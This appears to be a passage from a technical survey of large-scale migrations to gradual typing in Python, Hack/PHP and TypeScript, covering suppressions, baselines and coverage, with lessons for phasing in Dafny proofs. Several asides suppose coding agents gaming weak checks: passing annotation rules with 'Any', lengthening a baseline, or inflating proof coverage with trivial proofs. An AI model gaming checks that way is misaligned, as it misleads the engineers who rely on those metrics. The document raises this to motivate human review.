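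A prover does far more computation than mypy, so waiting times will probably matter at least as much to a team phasing in proofs. The idea behind incremental checking still applies, because a Dafny caller relies only on a method's specification. A programmer can rewrite the body of `FindMax` without verifying its callers again.

### Raising coverage

Lehtosalo reports that no single strategy dominated. One of Dropbox's strategies was to tighten its requirements in stages. At first, a linter, a tool that flags questionable code, suggested adding annotations in files that already had some. Later the company required annotations in new Python files and in most existing ones.

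Eightfold's *From zero to type-safe* describes such a rule applied function by function. Eightfold, a software company with over four million lines of Python, could not spare a team to annotate old code. Whenever an engineer proposes a change to a partly typed module, a script looks for functions that consist entirely of new lines and blocks the change if any of them lacks a parameter or return annotation. Old functions may stay as they are, so annotation coverage grows as engineers add new ones. Once a module is fully annotated, its owners can move it to a stricter setting in which mypy itself rejects any unannotated function.

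The script tests only whether annotations exist, so `find_max(items: Any) -> Any` would pass. That is a weak rule for a coding agent told to get its change accepted. Dropbox's reports also listed sources of imprecision, such as explicit uses of `Any` and imports from libraries without types. Each week the mypy team emailed other teams their coverage and suggested what would be most valuable to annotate next.

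The most valuable code to annotate was usually the most widely used. A library module with hundreds of users was worth annotating, but an old service that Dropbox was about to replace was not. Łukasz Langa, who co-wrote PEP 484 and led a Python team at Facebook, Instagram's owner, explained why in a 2018 Talk Python podcast interview, *Gradual Typing of Production Applications*. Until someone annotates a central function, the checker accepts any use of it, so a team that annotates the callers first gets few warnings. When the team then annotates the central function, dozens of errors can appear at once in code that the engineer making the change has never seen.

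Dropbox also had code that Python's types could not describe. Much of its code used SQLAlchemy, a database library that relies heavily on Python's dynamic features, so the team wrote stubs and a mypy plugin for it.

### Unchecked imports and separate islands

At first only a small number of files were in the mypy build, the set of files that mypy checked. A file joined when someone added its first annotation. Anything that a checked file imported from outside the build had the type `Any`, which hid errors like this one:

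```python
from stats import find_max      # stats.py is outside the build

def headline(titles: list[str]) -> str:
    return find_max(titles)     # accepted, because find_max is Any
```

`headline` is annotated as returning text but returns a position. If someone later annotates `find_max` as returning an `int`, mypy reports an error in `headline`, which nobody has changed. Lehtosalo writes that adding a file to the build typically exposed problems elsewhere in the codebase.

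The worst case was two islands of checked code separated by unchecked code. Suppose one island treats a file's identifier as an `int` and the other as a `str`. Mypy accepts both as long as only `Any` connects them. When the build grew to join two such islands, their types proved incompatible and engineers had to change many annotations. Lehtosalo concludes that the team should have added the basic library modules much earlier. Two verified modules could contradict each other in the same way if each made its own assumptions about the unverified code between them.

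Dropbox also tried to automate annotation. A tool called PyAnnotate recorded the types of values while tests ran and inserted matching annotations. Few engineers used it, because collecting the types was slow and the results often needed a lot of manual correction. The team considered running it on every test build or on a small share of live requests, but decided both were too risky. A separate tool inferred types from the source code in simple cases. In the end, the engineers responsible for the code annotated most of it by hand.

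### MonkeyType and the pace at Instagram

Instagram had more success with the same idea. In December 2017, it had hundreds of engineers working on well over a million lines of Python. According to Instagram Engineering's *Let your code type-hint itself* (2017), annotating code by hand had been discouraging because one module could take hours. Instagram's tool, MonkeyType, records the types of each function's arguments and results while a program runs, then generates annotations from them.

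MonkeyType can trace a test suite, but tests often use fake objects, and Instagram found some that accidentally passed types that production code did not. Instagram therefore continuously traced a small random sample of live requests. An engineer who wanted to annotate a module ran one command to see the proposed types and another to write them into the code, then fixed any errors. Most of the types were sensible, though Langa had expected the tool to fail, and annotation rose sharply once engineers started using it. This is probably partly because Instagram was willing to trace live traffic, which Dropbox had ruled out.

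Recorded types show what a function received, which may differ from what it should accept. If every sampled call to `find_max` passes integers, MonkeyType proposes `list[int]`, although the function also works on text. Eightfold, which also used MonkeyType, found that it gave a function meant for any kind of list a long union of every type recorded. Engineers had to replace the union with a general type by hand. Inferring specifications from runs would be riskier. If `find_max` contained `<` in place of `>`, a tool could propose that it returns the position of the smallest item, and the code would satisfy that specification.

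In December 2017 Instagram reported annotations on over a third of its functions. A few weeks later Langa put the figure at close to 30 percent, so neither number is exact. A Meta engineer says in Meta's *Open‑sourcing Pyrefly* (2026) that Instagram's developers now write almost entirely typed Python and get errors if they leave annotations out. Enforcement has been weaker elsewhere in the company. The codebase has also grown enormously, and Jane Street's *Pyrefly*, a talk by a Meta engineer, gives over 20 million lines for Instagram's server. Most of that code is therefore newer than the migration, which suggests that rules for new code raised coverage more than annotating old code did. Such rules should matter even more where agents are adding code quickly.

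### Fewer bad changes, but no visible drop in errors

Langa looked for a reduction in production type errors from typing and could not find one. Carl Meyer, who led the typing work at Instagram, instead counted how often a newly released change introduced a type error, and by Langa's account that had become almost ten times rarer. Langa explains that the steady background of errors came mostly from unlikely situations affecting a few users, whereas type checking stopped engineers from releasing new mistakes.

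The explanation is plausible, but Langa gave no counts and no comparison with similar code that lacked types. Langa also noticed that engineers outside the typing effort began to see useful warnings only after annotations covered more than about 10 percent of functions. Partial coverage also confused some of them. Meyer (2018), in *Type-checked Python in the real world*, lists a common complaint that mypy objected to code in one place and accepted it in another. This happened because mypy skipped unannotated functions. Meyer suggested showing engineers which code mypy had checked.

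### Pyre and the retreat from strictness

Facebook began building its own checker, Pyre, around 2017, partly because mypy was too slow for its codebases and partly to find security flaws. Security engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed error, so Pyre was strict. Its users complained often about cases like this:

```python
def size_of(box: Box) -> int:
    if isinstance(box.size, int):
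        record(box)
        return box.size     # Pyre: this might now be a str
    return 0
```

Suppose `box.size` can hold an `int` or a `str`, and a function checks that it is an `int`, calls `record`, and then uses it as an integer. Pyre reports an error because `record` might have replaced the integer with text after the check. Pyre is technically right, and copying `box.size` into a local variable before the check removes the error. Users still found the rule tiresome, and Pyre's successor, Pyrefly, accepts the code. In *Lessons from Pyre that Shaped Pyrefly*, the Pyrefly team writes, "We chose usability over absolute soundness". Pyrefly has since become the default checker for Instagram's developers.

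While Instagram's coverage kept rising, its checker became more permissive in at least one respect. A team may not move steadily from weaker guarantees to stronger ones. People who read code written by agents might still object to a tiresome rule, even though the agents won't.

### Static Python

Instagram moved in the other direction for a small part of its server. Static Python, its sound subset of Python, has been in production since April 2021. Lu, Greenman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Gradual Soundness* that an ordinary list type gets only a shallow check, but engineers can choose concrete types, which the language enforces in full. With a concrete type, `find_max` accepts only a checked list, which tests each item that unchecked code adds. `find_max` can then test a single tag on the list instead of checking every item.

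Concrete types spread through a codebase. The concrete version of `find_max` would reject an ordinary `[3, 1]`, even though both items are integers. The caller has to build the list with a special constructor, so every function that creates or passes on such a list may need editing. Of the 541 modules Instagram had converted by December 2021, only nine used concrete types.

To measure the effect on speed, Instagram ran the new code on one group of servers and the old code on another. It then loaded both groups to capacity and compared how many requests each handled per second.

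| Stage | What the team converted | Gain in requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| First use | A few modules previously compiled to C with another tool | 0.7% |
| First half of 2021 | Frequently run modules | 1% |
| Second half of 2021 | More of these, plus the output of a code generator | 2% |

The total of 3.7 percent is approximate, since the server's code and traffic changed between measurements. Lu and colleagues examined 30 of the conversions that had improved speed and found mostly minor edits, so rewriting probably doesn't explain the gain. But Static Python runs on Instagram's modified version of Python, which has its own compiler and which few companies could maintain. Without fine-tuning, two of the four small public benchmarks ran slightly slower with types than without.

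One change to the code generator produced 417 of the 541 modules, and engineers converted the other 124 by hand. Stronger guarantees may be easiest to impose on machine-written code, although a generator's output is much more uniform than an AI agent's.

Static Python also exposed errors in code that had already passed Pyre. Sometimes unchecked code had passed in values of the wrong type, a use of `Any` had hidden a mismatch, or an engineer had suppressed a warning with a comment. Programmers had also made some annotations deliberately false, because true ones would have forced them to handle a rare case everywhere. Lu and colleagues don't count these errors, but their list is a useful guide to what unenforced types miss.

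To get this speed, Static Python's designers gave up the gradual guarantee, so deleting a correct annotation can break a program. For example, if a typed class has a method that returns an `int`, Static Python rejects a typed subclass that overrides the method without declaring a return type. The designers cared more about letting engineers bring in untyped modules with few edits.

Researchers at Brown University built a formal model of Static Python, and the work led to 26 bug reports. Five of the reports were about soundness, and one of those bugs could crash the program with a memory error. In another case, Static Python accepted a function that was declared to return a string but could return `None`, and its test suite listed that as the correct behaviour.

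### Success stories and an abandoned migration

The people behind these accounts had a stake in both the tools and the migrations. Lehtosalo wrote mypy. Meyer campaigned for types at Instagram, supplied the tenfold figure and co-wrote the Static Python paper, which had three Meta authors and some Meta funding. Lehtosalo's post ends with a recruitment notice and the remark that nobody Lehtosalo had talked to regretted adopting types, but people who talk to mypy's author aren't a random sample. The admissions of failure are more convincing, since the companies had little to gain from them. None of the accounts totals the hours engineers spent annotating, so they can't show whether the benefits justified the effort.

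Lucy Linder's *When plans go astray* describes a failed attempt to introduce mypy at her company. The company started with one of its smallest applications, a Django web application that had been in production for years. Linder turned on mypy's strict mode and used a tool to add a suppression comment to every line that failed, which amounts to a baseline written into the code. Then she tried to write a new feature with full types.

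Much of the existing code was hard to type-check. Many database fields could be empty, so mypy required a check for `None` at each use, even where the program's logic ruled out an empty value. The application relied on mixins, small classes whose methods use attributes that another class will supply. Mypy rejected these unless Linder described the missing attributes in a separate class. More than thirty classes depended on a generic type that Django did not support, and declaring it made the program crash. Linder's workaround gave mypy one parent class and the running program another, but it was long and ugly.

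The company reverted the change. It could have kept the suppression comments and continued, but Linder thought that would defeat the purpose. She concluded that a Python project needs type checking from the start.

Instagram's server also uses Django, so Linder's conclusion is too strong. But Instagram had a team to build tools for the migration, and Dropbox could write a plugin when mypy couldn't handle a library. Dropbox also tightened its rules over several years, whereas Linder began with the strictest settings on an application that may have been too small to justify the effort. Most teams that try to phase in proofs will have resources closer to hers, unless agents can write the missing plugins and library specifications for them.

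## Company accounts: PHP and JavaScript

Python belongs to a large community, so Dropbox and Instagram had to fit their checkers around the language. Facebook had more freedom with PHP. It designed its own typed dialect, Hack, and wrote the checker and runtime, so it could change any of the three to suit its migration. Other companies adopted Hack or Facebook's JavaScript checker, Flow, and some later had to migrate again when Facebook's plans changed.

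### How Facebook converted its PHP

In 2012 two Facebook engineers started strict-mode, a statically checked version of PHP that became Hack. One of them recalls in the foreword to O'Reilly's *Hack and HHVM* that Facebook put Hack code into production that June without management approval. Engineers came to write most new code in Hack, and the company then converted the rest automatically, tens of millions of lines in all. When Facebook (2014) released Hack to the public, it had moved nearly its entire PHP codebase within about a year. Some engineers had converted their own code unasked, and tools had rewritten other code in bulk.

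Most PHP files were already valid Hack, so a conversion could begin with a change to the file's opening tag. Hack's designers dropped only a handful of PHP features that no checker could follow, such as variables whose names the program computes while it runs. Each file then had a mode, which engineers could tighten later. O'Reilly's *Typechecking with Hack* describes the modes as they stood in the mid-2010s:

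| File | Opening line | What the checker does | May it call PHP files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | `<?php` | Ignores the file | Yes |
| Decl mode | `<?hh // decl` | Reads the function signatures, skips the bodies | Yes |
| Partial mode | `<?hh` | Checks whatever it can, requires no annotations | Yes |
| Strict mode | `<?hh // strict` | Requires annotations on all named functions and properties | No |

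Decl mode exists for migration. Strict code can't call a PHP function, but it can call a function in a decl file, and the checker accepts that function's declared types without checking its body. A team could therefore write strict new code on top of old code that nobody had cleaned up. A strict file can also receive an unannotated value from a partial file and use it in any way, so run-time type errors become impossible only when every file is strict, according to O'Reilly's chapter.

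Unlike Python, Hack enforces annotations on parameters and return values while the program runs. If unchecked code passes "banana" to a Hack version of `find_max` that expects a list, the program halts at the call. Facebook's stated reasons were that enforcement catches mistakes the checker misses while annotations are incomplete, and that it lets the virtual machine, HHVM, generate faster code by relying on the types.

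Enforcement also makes bulk conversion riskier, because a wrong annotation guessed by a tool can halt a program that used to work. Hack offers soft annotations as a middle step, which log a warning when a value has the wrong type but let the program continue. A team phasing in specifications could similarly log violations of a new precondition for a few weeks before enforcing it.

### Restricting the suppressions

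A suppression comment in Hack includes the number of the error it silences. For example, `HH_FIXME[4110]` silences type mismatches on the next line. The comment has no effect on the running program, so the error can surface elsewhere. In an example from the HHVM documentation, a function declared to return a list of integers returns a list containing the text "foo", and a comment suppresses the type error. The program halts later, when a different function passes "foo" to something that needs an integer.

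Because every comment has a number, a project can control suppressions by kind. In older versions, once engineers had removed the last suppression of one kind, they could ban that kind for good. HHVM (2020) reversed the default in version 4.62. A project now has to list each kind it permits in a configuration file, and any suppression of an unlisted kind is an error. The developers thought few projects could empty the list, and their own standard library needed 17 kinds.

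They did urge every project to ban suppressions in declarations, such as a function's signature. A suppression inside a function body hides a mistake in one place, while one that hides a missing return type weakens the checking of every caller. The equivalent for proofs is an unproved postcondition on a widely used function.

`UNSAFE_CAST`, added later, covers a single expression and requires the programmer to write down both its actual and expected types. HHVM (2021) introduced it as a slightly safer alternative to the comments, which silence every related error on the line. Similarly, in Dafny an `assume` covers one fact, while the marker `{:verify false}` skips the proof of a whole method. Hack's list of permitted kinds of exception would suit code written by agents, because an agent could introduce a new kind only by editing one short file, which a human could watch.

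### Hack's split from PHP, and Slack

Facebook promised in 2014 that HHVM would go on running ordinary PHP, and Facebook (2015) repeated the commitment when PHP 7 appeared. Two years later the team behind HHVM (2017) announced that it would not target PHP 7. It argued that supporting both languages would compromise both, and it wanted to remove PHP features that got in the way of speed and checking. References were one of these. After the lines

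```php
$a = 10;
$b = &$a;
$b = 'not an int';
```

`$a` contains text because `&` makes `$b` another name for `$a`. In partial mode, Hack's checker ignored references and still treated `$a` as an integer.

HHVM's *Ending PHP Support, and The Future Of Hack* (2018) told users to move either entirely to Hack or entirely to PHP 7. HHVM 4.0 dropped PHP support in February 2019. Over the next year, strict mode became the default for Hack files, and a new option let a project treat every file as strict. By then Facebook had run HHVM almost exclusively on Hack for years, so it could remove the gradual migration path it had used itself.

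Slack, one of the companies that followed, launched on PHP 5 in 2014, moved to HHVM in 2016 for speed, and then began converting to Hack. Scott Sandler, an engineer at Slack, explains that the company began in partial mode and switched each file to strict mode once it was fully typed, so that it stayed fully typed. Engineers were won over by the shape, a type that lists a record's named fields and the type of each one. Before shapes, an engineer who wanted to call a function with a dozen optional settings had to read the function's body to find the settings' names.

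Sandler also found that adding types piece by piece made him think harder about them than Java or Go had, because he had to justify the time each one took. That motive won't carry over to an agent, which can write an annotation in almost no time.

The split between Hack and PHP forced Slack to eliminate all its PHP code, including outside packages, and it lost access to most of PHP's open-source library code. Sandler writes that keeping up with Hack's rapid changes in a large codebase is nearly a full-time job, and that a gradual move from PHP to Hack is no longer feasible for anyone else. He still judges the move worthwhile, but he gives no counts of bugs or hours, although the abstract of a Slack talk, php[architect]'s *Hacklang at Slack*, lists fewer defects as a goal. Slack later wrote its own Hack checker, Hakana, which it also uses to delete unused functions in bulk, according to It's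 FOSS.

Few other companies stayed with HHVM. The hosting company Platform.sh reported in *HHVM deploys off into the sunset* that, by its own statistics, HHVM was virtually unused. PHP 7 had erased HHVM's speed advantage, and customers had gone back to PHP. Teams that choose a verifier today face a similar and probably larger risk, because a few organisations maintain most of these tools and users have little say in what changes.

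### Types inside PHP

Sandler's complaint about PHP 5 was that it had no way to declare return types, the types of an object's properties, or simple types such as integers. PHP's own developers closed these gaps one version at a time:

| Version | Year | New declarations |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2004 | Classes as parameter types |
| 7.0 | 2015 | `int`, `string` and other simple types; return types |
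| 7.1 | 2016 | Types that also allow an empty value, such as `?int` |
| 7.4 | 2019 | Types for properties |
| 8.0 | 2020 | Unions, such as an integer or a string |

PHP enforces type declarations when the program runs. By default it tries to convert a simple value first, so a function that expects an `int` receives 5 if the caller passes the text "5". If the calling file begins with `declare(strict_types=1)`, the call causes an error instead. The setting applies to calls made from that file, so a library author can't impose it on the library's users, and a team can turn it on in one file without breaking the others.

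PHP still has no declaration for a list of integers, only for an array. Programmers put the finer type in a comment:

```php
/** @param list<int> $items */
function findMax(array $items): int
```

PHP ignores the comment, but two separate checkers read it. Ondřej Mirtes released PHPStan in 2016, and the video company Vimeo released Psalm the same year. Matt Brown, who wrote Psalm, later wrote Hakana at Slack. PHP itself rejects "banana" in any call to `findMax`. Only a checker rejects `["pear"]`, and only in code that it checks. PHP's own checks resemble the shallow checks in Greenman and Felleisen's comparison, except that PHP never tests the items.

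PHPStan groups its checks into numbered levels, and each level includes the ones below it. Level 0 finds basic mistakes, such as calling `findMax()` with no argument. Level 5 checks the types of arguments, so it rejects `findMax(["pear"])`. Level 6 reports missing types, and level 8 reports code that uses a possibly empty value without testing for it. Level 9 allows an explicit `mixed` value, which can be of any type, only where another `mixed` is expected. Version 2.0 added level 10, which applies the same rule to values with missing types. Psalm numbers its levels in the opposite direction, from 8, the most lenient, to 1. According to Psalm's *Dealing with code issues*, a project can also choose whether each kind of problem fails the run, prints a message without failing it, or is ignored.

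Hack's modes let developers raise strictness one file at a time, while a PHPStan level applies to the whole project, so raising the level on an old codebase produces a large number of errors at once.

### A baseline at work

Suppose a company moves from level 4 to level 5 and PHPStan reports 500 errors in code that has been running for years. One command stores them all in a baseline file. An entry, slightly simplified, looks like this:

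```
message: Parameter #1 $items of function findMax expects list<int>, string given.
count:   2
path:    src/report.php
```

It allows two errors with exactly this message in `report.php`. From then on, the team runs PHPStan on every proposed change:

| Change | Errors in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a message to users | 500 | Passes |
| A new file that passes text to `findMax` | 501 | Blocked, with only the new error shown |
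| A third bad call in `report.php` | 501 | Blocked, because the entry allows two |
| Correcting one of the two old calls | 499 | Blocked until someone lowers the count to 1 |
| Correcting one old call and adding another like it in `report.php` | 500 | Passes |

As the fourth row shows, an engineer who fixes an old error also has to remove its allowance from the baseline, so PHPStan will report the error if it returns. The last row shows a gap. PHPStan matches errors by message, file and number of occurrences, so it can't detect that one of the two is new. Anyone can also run the command again and add the 501st error to the baseline. A company that lets agents change code should therefore require a human to approve any change that makes the baseline longer.

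TypeScript has no built-in baseline, so engineers at TikTok wrote one. Guo and Wu, in *Modernizing your TypeScript codebase with bulk suppressions*, explain that they wanted to keep old errors out of the source code because engineers who see suppression comments everywhere stop objecting to new ones. Their tool ties each stored error to the function that contains it, so a new function in an old file gets the full checks, and moving an old function within its file doesn't affect its stored errors. In their first round they converted 51 projects with 18,998 files. Only 4,017 files needed stored errors, and the rest, nearly four in five, could follow the new rules immediately. Guo and Wu don't report how many stored errors engineers later fixed. They say the team will fix them when, or if, someone has to work on those files.

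A baseline for proofs would need a different design. A type checker can list all the type errors in old code because the type system already defines them. A verifier has little to report about a function with no specification, so the baseline would have to list the functions that lack one. The baseline might also be unstable. If a small edit makes Dafny miss a proof it found before, Dafny reports an error even though the function is no less correct.

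### Flow and TypeScript

Facebook released Flow, a gradual checker for JavaScript, in 2014, two years after Microsoft released TypeScript. Flow originally did more of the work itself. Take an unannotated function:

```js
function shout(word) {
  return word.toUpperCase();
}
shout(7);
```

Flow traced the 7 into `shout` and reported that numbers have no `toUpperCase`. TypeScript in strict mode requires a type for `word` and then checks the call against it. Flow's approach needs fewer annotations, but the checker has to follow values from one function into another, which takes a lot of computation in a large codebase. Flow's developers later added a mode that requires annotations at the boundaries between files. Dafny requires specifications at those boundaries from the start.

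Stripe, the payments company, adopted Flow in 2016, and Yelp chose it in early 2017 for its speed and its support for React, Facebook's library for building web pages. By the early 2020s both wanted to stop using Flow. Stripe's engineers complained that it used so much memory that it locked up their laptops. Yelp's *Migrating a large Flow monorepo to TypeScript* (2026) describes the more general problem that thousands more packages had declaration files for TypeScript than for Flow. In 2021 the Flow team announced that it would focus on Facebook's internal needs. TypeScript is unsound by design, but neither company cited this as a reason to hesitate.

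### One pull request or 570 packages

Airbnb had estimated from its own incident reports that TypeScript would have prevented 38 percent of the incidents, according to O'Reilly's *Migrating to TypeScript*. Airbnb's *ts-migrate* compares two ways to bring TypeScript into an existing JavaScript codebase. Engineers can convert one file at a time, fixing its errors before moving to the next, while product work continues. Or a program called a codemod can convert everything at once and silence the remaining errors. Airbnb preferred the second way because engineers wouldn't have to remember which files had types, and correcting one type is much easier than correcting a whole file and everything it depends on.

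Airbnb's tool, ts-migrate, renames the files, adds the types it can work out, and then makes the rest compile. Simplified, its output looks like this:

```ts
function headline(titles: $TSFixMe) {
  const box = {};
  // @ts-ignore: Property 'text' does not exist on type '{}'.
  box.text = titles[findMax(titles)];
  return box;
}
```

`$TSFixMe` is another name for `any`, chosen so that engineers can search for the places where Airbnb's tool could not supply a more specific type. The tool converted projects of more than 50,000 lines in a day. When Airbnb described it in 2020, 86 percent of the company's six million lines of front-end code was TypeScript. That figure overstates type coverage because it includes functions like `headline`, which use `$TSFixMe`.

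*Migrating millions of lines of code to TypeScript* describes how Stripe used the same approach on its largest JavaScript codebase, converting 3.7 million lines from Flow to TypeScript in a single change on Sunday, March 6, 2022. Engineers had spent about a year improving a conversion program that Airtable had published. Where Flow code left out a type that TypeScript required, the program inserted the type Flow had inferred. The first full trial produced more than 97,000 errors. The team grouped them by kind, repaired the conversion program to fix the largest groups, and suppressed the remaining 37,000.

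Types are removed before the program runs, so the new annotations themselves couldn't break anything. The bugs that testing found came from incidental changes, such as renaming translation files that a component still looked for by their old `.js` names. Dafny also removes its proofs from the compiled program. An agent could therefore add proofs in bulk to existing code in a language like Dafny with little risk to users, as long as it didn't change the code that runs.

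Tyler Krupicka, one of the Stripe engineers who led the work, explains why the team rejected a gradual conversion (devtools.fm, *Tyler Krupicka*, 2022). He thought that going file by file would suit a codebase with no types, because every typed file is a gain. Going file by file from Flow to TypeScript, engineers would have to generate Flow types for TypeScript code and TypeScript types for Flow code, keep both checkers running in their editors, or accept unchecked boundaries in the meantime. He also doubted that a partial migration would ever finish, guessing that about one in twenty large migrations reaches 100 percent.

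Most companies that add proofs will start from code without specifications, and Krupicka favoured the gradual route in that case. His objection to it would apply to a company that already has proofs in one verifier and wants to switch to another.

Yelp migrated gradually from Flow to TypeScript anyway. It refused to suppress type errors in bulk because, in its experience, code that loses type coverage almost never regains it. It converted its 570 packages one at a time, starting with those that didn't depend on any other unconverted package, so it only had to translate types from TypeScript to Flow. Freckle's *Hello TypeScript* (2023) describes the same conversion order, which an educational software team chose after finding that a one-step conversion didn't give the safety guarantees it wanted.

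Yelp's engineers finished in February 2026, after three years and seven months. About 100 packages were ready when the tools went out to product teams in May 2023, and 270 were ready six months later. Progress then slowed because teams had features to build. Yelp scored each package by how many others it was holding up, asked the owners of the high-scoring ones to go first, and finally set quarterly deadlines, which worked much better than waiting for volunteers. Early in the project, a fault switched off type checking for a few days, and the number of new errors that built up alarmed the team. If agents write code faster than people, errors would presumably build up faster too.

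Both companies tried to automate more of the work. Yelp found that the language models of early 2023 weren't good enough to correct leftover errors, and that even those available near the end of its migration couldn't reliably convert a whole package on their own. Handsontable's *From 342,000 Lines of JavaScript to TypeScript* reports a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, converted 49,000 lines and left about 900 errors once the team required a type everywhere. The errors clustered around patterns that had worried engineers for years, such as the mixins that Linder also couldn't handle.

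### What became of the suppressions

Bulk suppression is a loan against later work, and few companies have published whether they repaid it. Stripe and Yelp give enough numbers for a comparison:

| | Stripe | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Lines converted | 3.7 million | 1.4 million |
| Time | About a year of preparation, then one weekend | 3 years 7 months |
| Suppressions at the end | 37,000 | About 6,000 |
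| Suppressions per 1,000 lines | 10 | 4 |
| Type coverage | Slightly higher than under Flow | 96.44%, up from 83.15% |

About 2,000 of Yelp's suppressions came from the last few dozen packages, whose owners had no time to convert them. Yelp's team added those suppressions automatically, against its original rule, so the migration could end.

Converting Stripe's Flow code to TypeScript multiplied its suppressions by seven, from about 5,000, but coverage rose because TypeScript had declaration files for many outside libraries that Flow had treated as `any`. A count of suppressions can therefore be misleading, since one import of an untyped library can hide more code from the checker than hundreds of suppression comments without adding to the count.

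Krupicka said in the interview, published in June 2022, that suppressions had fallen from roughly 38,000 to about 30,000. Some engineers had spent the first Monday clearing them out of their own folders. About a fifth disappeared in the first three months or so, when enthusiasm was highest, and Stripe hasn't published a later count. Airbnb wrote only that it still had "a good number" left. We can't tell from these accounts whether Yelp is right to believe that lost coverage rarely comes back.

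Stripe and Airbnb did find a way to catch comments that were no longer needed. The older comment, `@ts-ignore`, silences the next line whether or not it contains an error. With `@ts-expect-error`, added in 2020, TypeScript reports an error if the next line has none. When someone repairs a type in a shared module, the checker then flags every comment that has become unnecessary. Airbnb switched to the new comment, and Stripe used it from the start. Proof tools could treat unproved assumptions the same way, by periodically trying to prove each `assume` and reporting those that have become provable.

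### Turbo and Svelte

Two well-known JavaScript projects moved away from TypeScript files in 2023, and only one gave up type checking. Turbo, a library from the software company 37signals, makes web pages load faster. In September 2023 David Heinemeier Hansson, a co-owner of the company and the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, announced that version 8 would drop TypeScript. He wrote that he liked JavaScript, that five years had not changed his mind about TypeScript, and that types cluttered the code for little benefit. He complained that "things that should be easy become hard" and that hard things end up as `any`, as quoted in Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Removes TypeScript From Turbo Framework, Upsets Community* (2023).

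According to the same report, most of the project's community was perplexed and disappointed, as much by how he made the change as by the change itself. *Type-Casting Doubt*, a reply from a developer who reimplemented Turbo in TypeScript, points out that much of the work of adopting TypeScript was already done, since the earlier conversion had involved substantial refactoring. 37signals' *Turbo 8 released* stood by the decision and described it as embracing the dynamic nature of JavaScript.

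Hansson gave no evidence about bugs and argued mainly from how the code felt to write. That argument matters less when an agent writes the code. Programmers who use Turbo from typed code lost the most. Volunteers now maintain a separate declaration file for them, but nothing checks that file against Turbo's source.

Svelte, a tool for building web interfaces, changed in May 2023, as the show notes of a Changelog interview with its creator, Rich Harris, record. Its maintainers moved the types into comments:

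```js
/**
 * @param {number[]} items
 * @returns {number}
 */
export function findMax(items) {
```

TypeScript's checker reads these comments and applies the same rules as before. Harris explained at the time that Svelte was keeping type safety and that its users would still get full types. The change let maintainers run and debug the source directly, without first compiling TypeScript to JavaScript. Some opponents of TypeScript welcomed the news as a vindication, but Harris rejected that interpretation.

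Specifications can also go in comments. Frama-C, a verifier for C, reads them there, so an ordinary C compiler can build the program whether or not it has been verified, and a team that abandons the verifier still has working code. A program written in Dafny needs Dafny's own compiler, so a company that adopts it is in much the same position as Slack with Hack.

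## Repository studies: coverage, escape hatches and bugs caught

The engineers who described their companies' migrations chose what to count, whereas outsiders can study public code themselves. GitHub holds the history of millions of projects, so researchers can measure how much code programmers have annotated, list the escape hatches, and test whether a type checker would have caught old bugs. But a repository records only what programmers committed. If mypy rejects `find_max(1234)` and the engineer corrects the call before committing it, the mistake won't appear in the project's history.

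### Annotations that no checker accepts

Python programmers took up annotations slowly at first. In *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (2020), Rak-amnouykit, McCrevan and colleagues searched almost 71,000 public repositories and found annotations in 2,678, fewer than 4 percent. Only 15 percent of those repositories passed mypy. Google's checker, PyType, often flagged different errors from mypy.

Wilson (2022), reviewing the paper, suggests that mypy's false alarms may explain the low pass rate. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues found false alarms but also many useful errors. Another likely reason is that many of these projects never ran a checker. Annotations help readers and editors even if nobody checks them, and these held information that a tool could not easily recover. When the researchers removed them, PyType failed to infer the types in 77 percent of cases.

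*The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* (Di Grazia and Pradel, 2022) followed 9,655 projects through 1.1 million commits. By 2021 about 7 percent of the projects had any annotations, and programmers in those projects had annotated fewer than a tenth of the places they could. Some teams annotated regularly, some in short sprints, and some only now and then. The code had type errors at 78.3 percent of commits.

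A single error adds every later commit to that figure until someone repairs it, so the figure does not mean that programmers ignored a warning about their own change four times out of five. Unlike a baseline, a count of commits with errors doesn't separate old errors from new ones.

Projects with more annotations also had more detected type errors, with a correlation of 0.704. This may be partly because larger projects probably have more of both. But Dropbox also saw errors rise when it added files to its mypy build, so a team that starts annotating will probably see its error count rise before it falls.

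Some projects had type annotations but did not pass a type checker, and the same could happen with specifications. An agent could write postconditions in comments above a thousand C functions, which would raise the specification count even if nobody ever ran Frama-C on them. A coverage target should count only the functions that the verifier has accepted.

### Coverage in 2026

Two more recent studies cover Python libraries. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) started from the 1,000 most-starred Python repositories on GitHub. *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* (Asare and Nadi, 2026) sampled much more widely from PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

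| | Magalhães and colleagues | Asare and Nadi |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries studied | 152 | 11,021 |
| What they counted | Every parameter, return value and variable | Functions, if fully annotated |
| Libraries with at least one annotation | 91% | 83% |
| Median coverage | 13.6% | 19.7% of functions, in libraries with any |
| Coverage of Flask, a web framework | 21.9% | 91.6% |

In both studies, most libraries have some annotations but few have many. Asare and Nadi failed to download nearly 21,000 of the 33,000 packages that met their criteria, so their sample may favour packages that are easy to install.

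The two figures for Flask differ by a factor of four, probably because the studies used different counting rules. Magalhães and colleagues counted local variables, which programmers seldom annotate because a checker can usually work out their types. Variables can't explain the whole gap, because Magalhães and colleagues found annotations on only 29 percent of Flask's parameters. They also read every Python file in the repository, whereas Asare and Nadi measured the package that users install. A repository normally includes tests, which often have no annotations.

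A company that sets a ratchet on proof coverage would also have to decide whether tests, generated code and one-line functions count. Otherwise an agent could raise the percentage by proving trivial functions or by moving unverified code somewhere the measure doesn't cover.

Low coverage matters a lot in functions that other people call, since those are the boundaries, and little in variables. In the 86 libraries with at least 10 percent coverage, Magalhães and colleagues found median coverage of 46 percent for parameters, 36 percent for return values and 6 percent for variables. They concluded that maintainers use annotations mainly to describe a library's interface to its users. Asare and Nadi tested this more directly by separating public functions from private ones, which only the library itself should call. In the median library, developers had annotated 14 percent of public functions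 and 37 percent of private ones. Langa advised starting with the functions that the most code depends on, but many library developers seem to have done the opposite.

Asare and Nadi also traced 5,014 libraries through at least four releases each. Coverage stayed roughly constant in 60 percent of them and grew in 18 percent. About 4 percent lost more than four-fifths of their peak coverage. The researchers found few explanations for removals, although one library's developers dropped a type hint because it caused an error.

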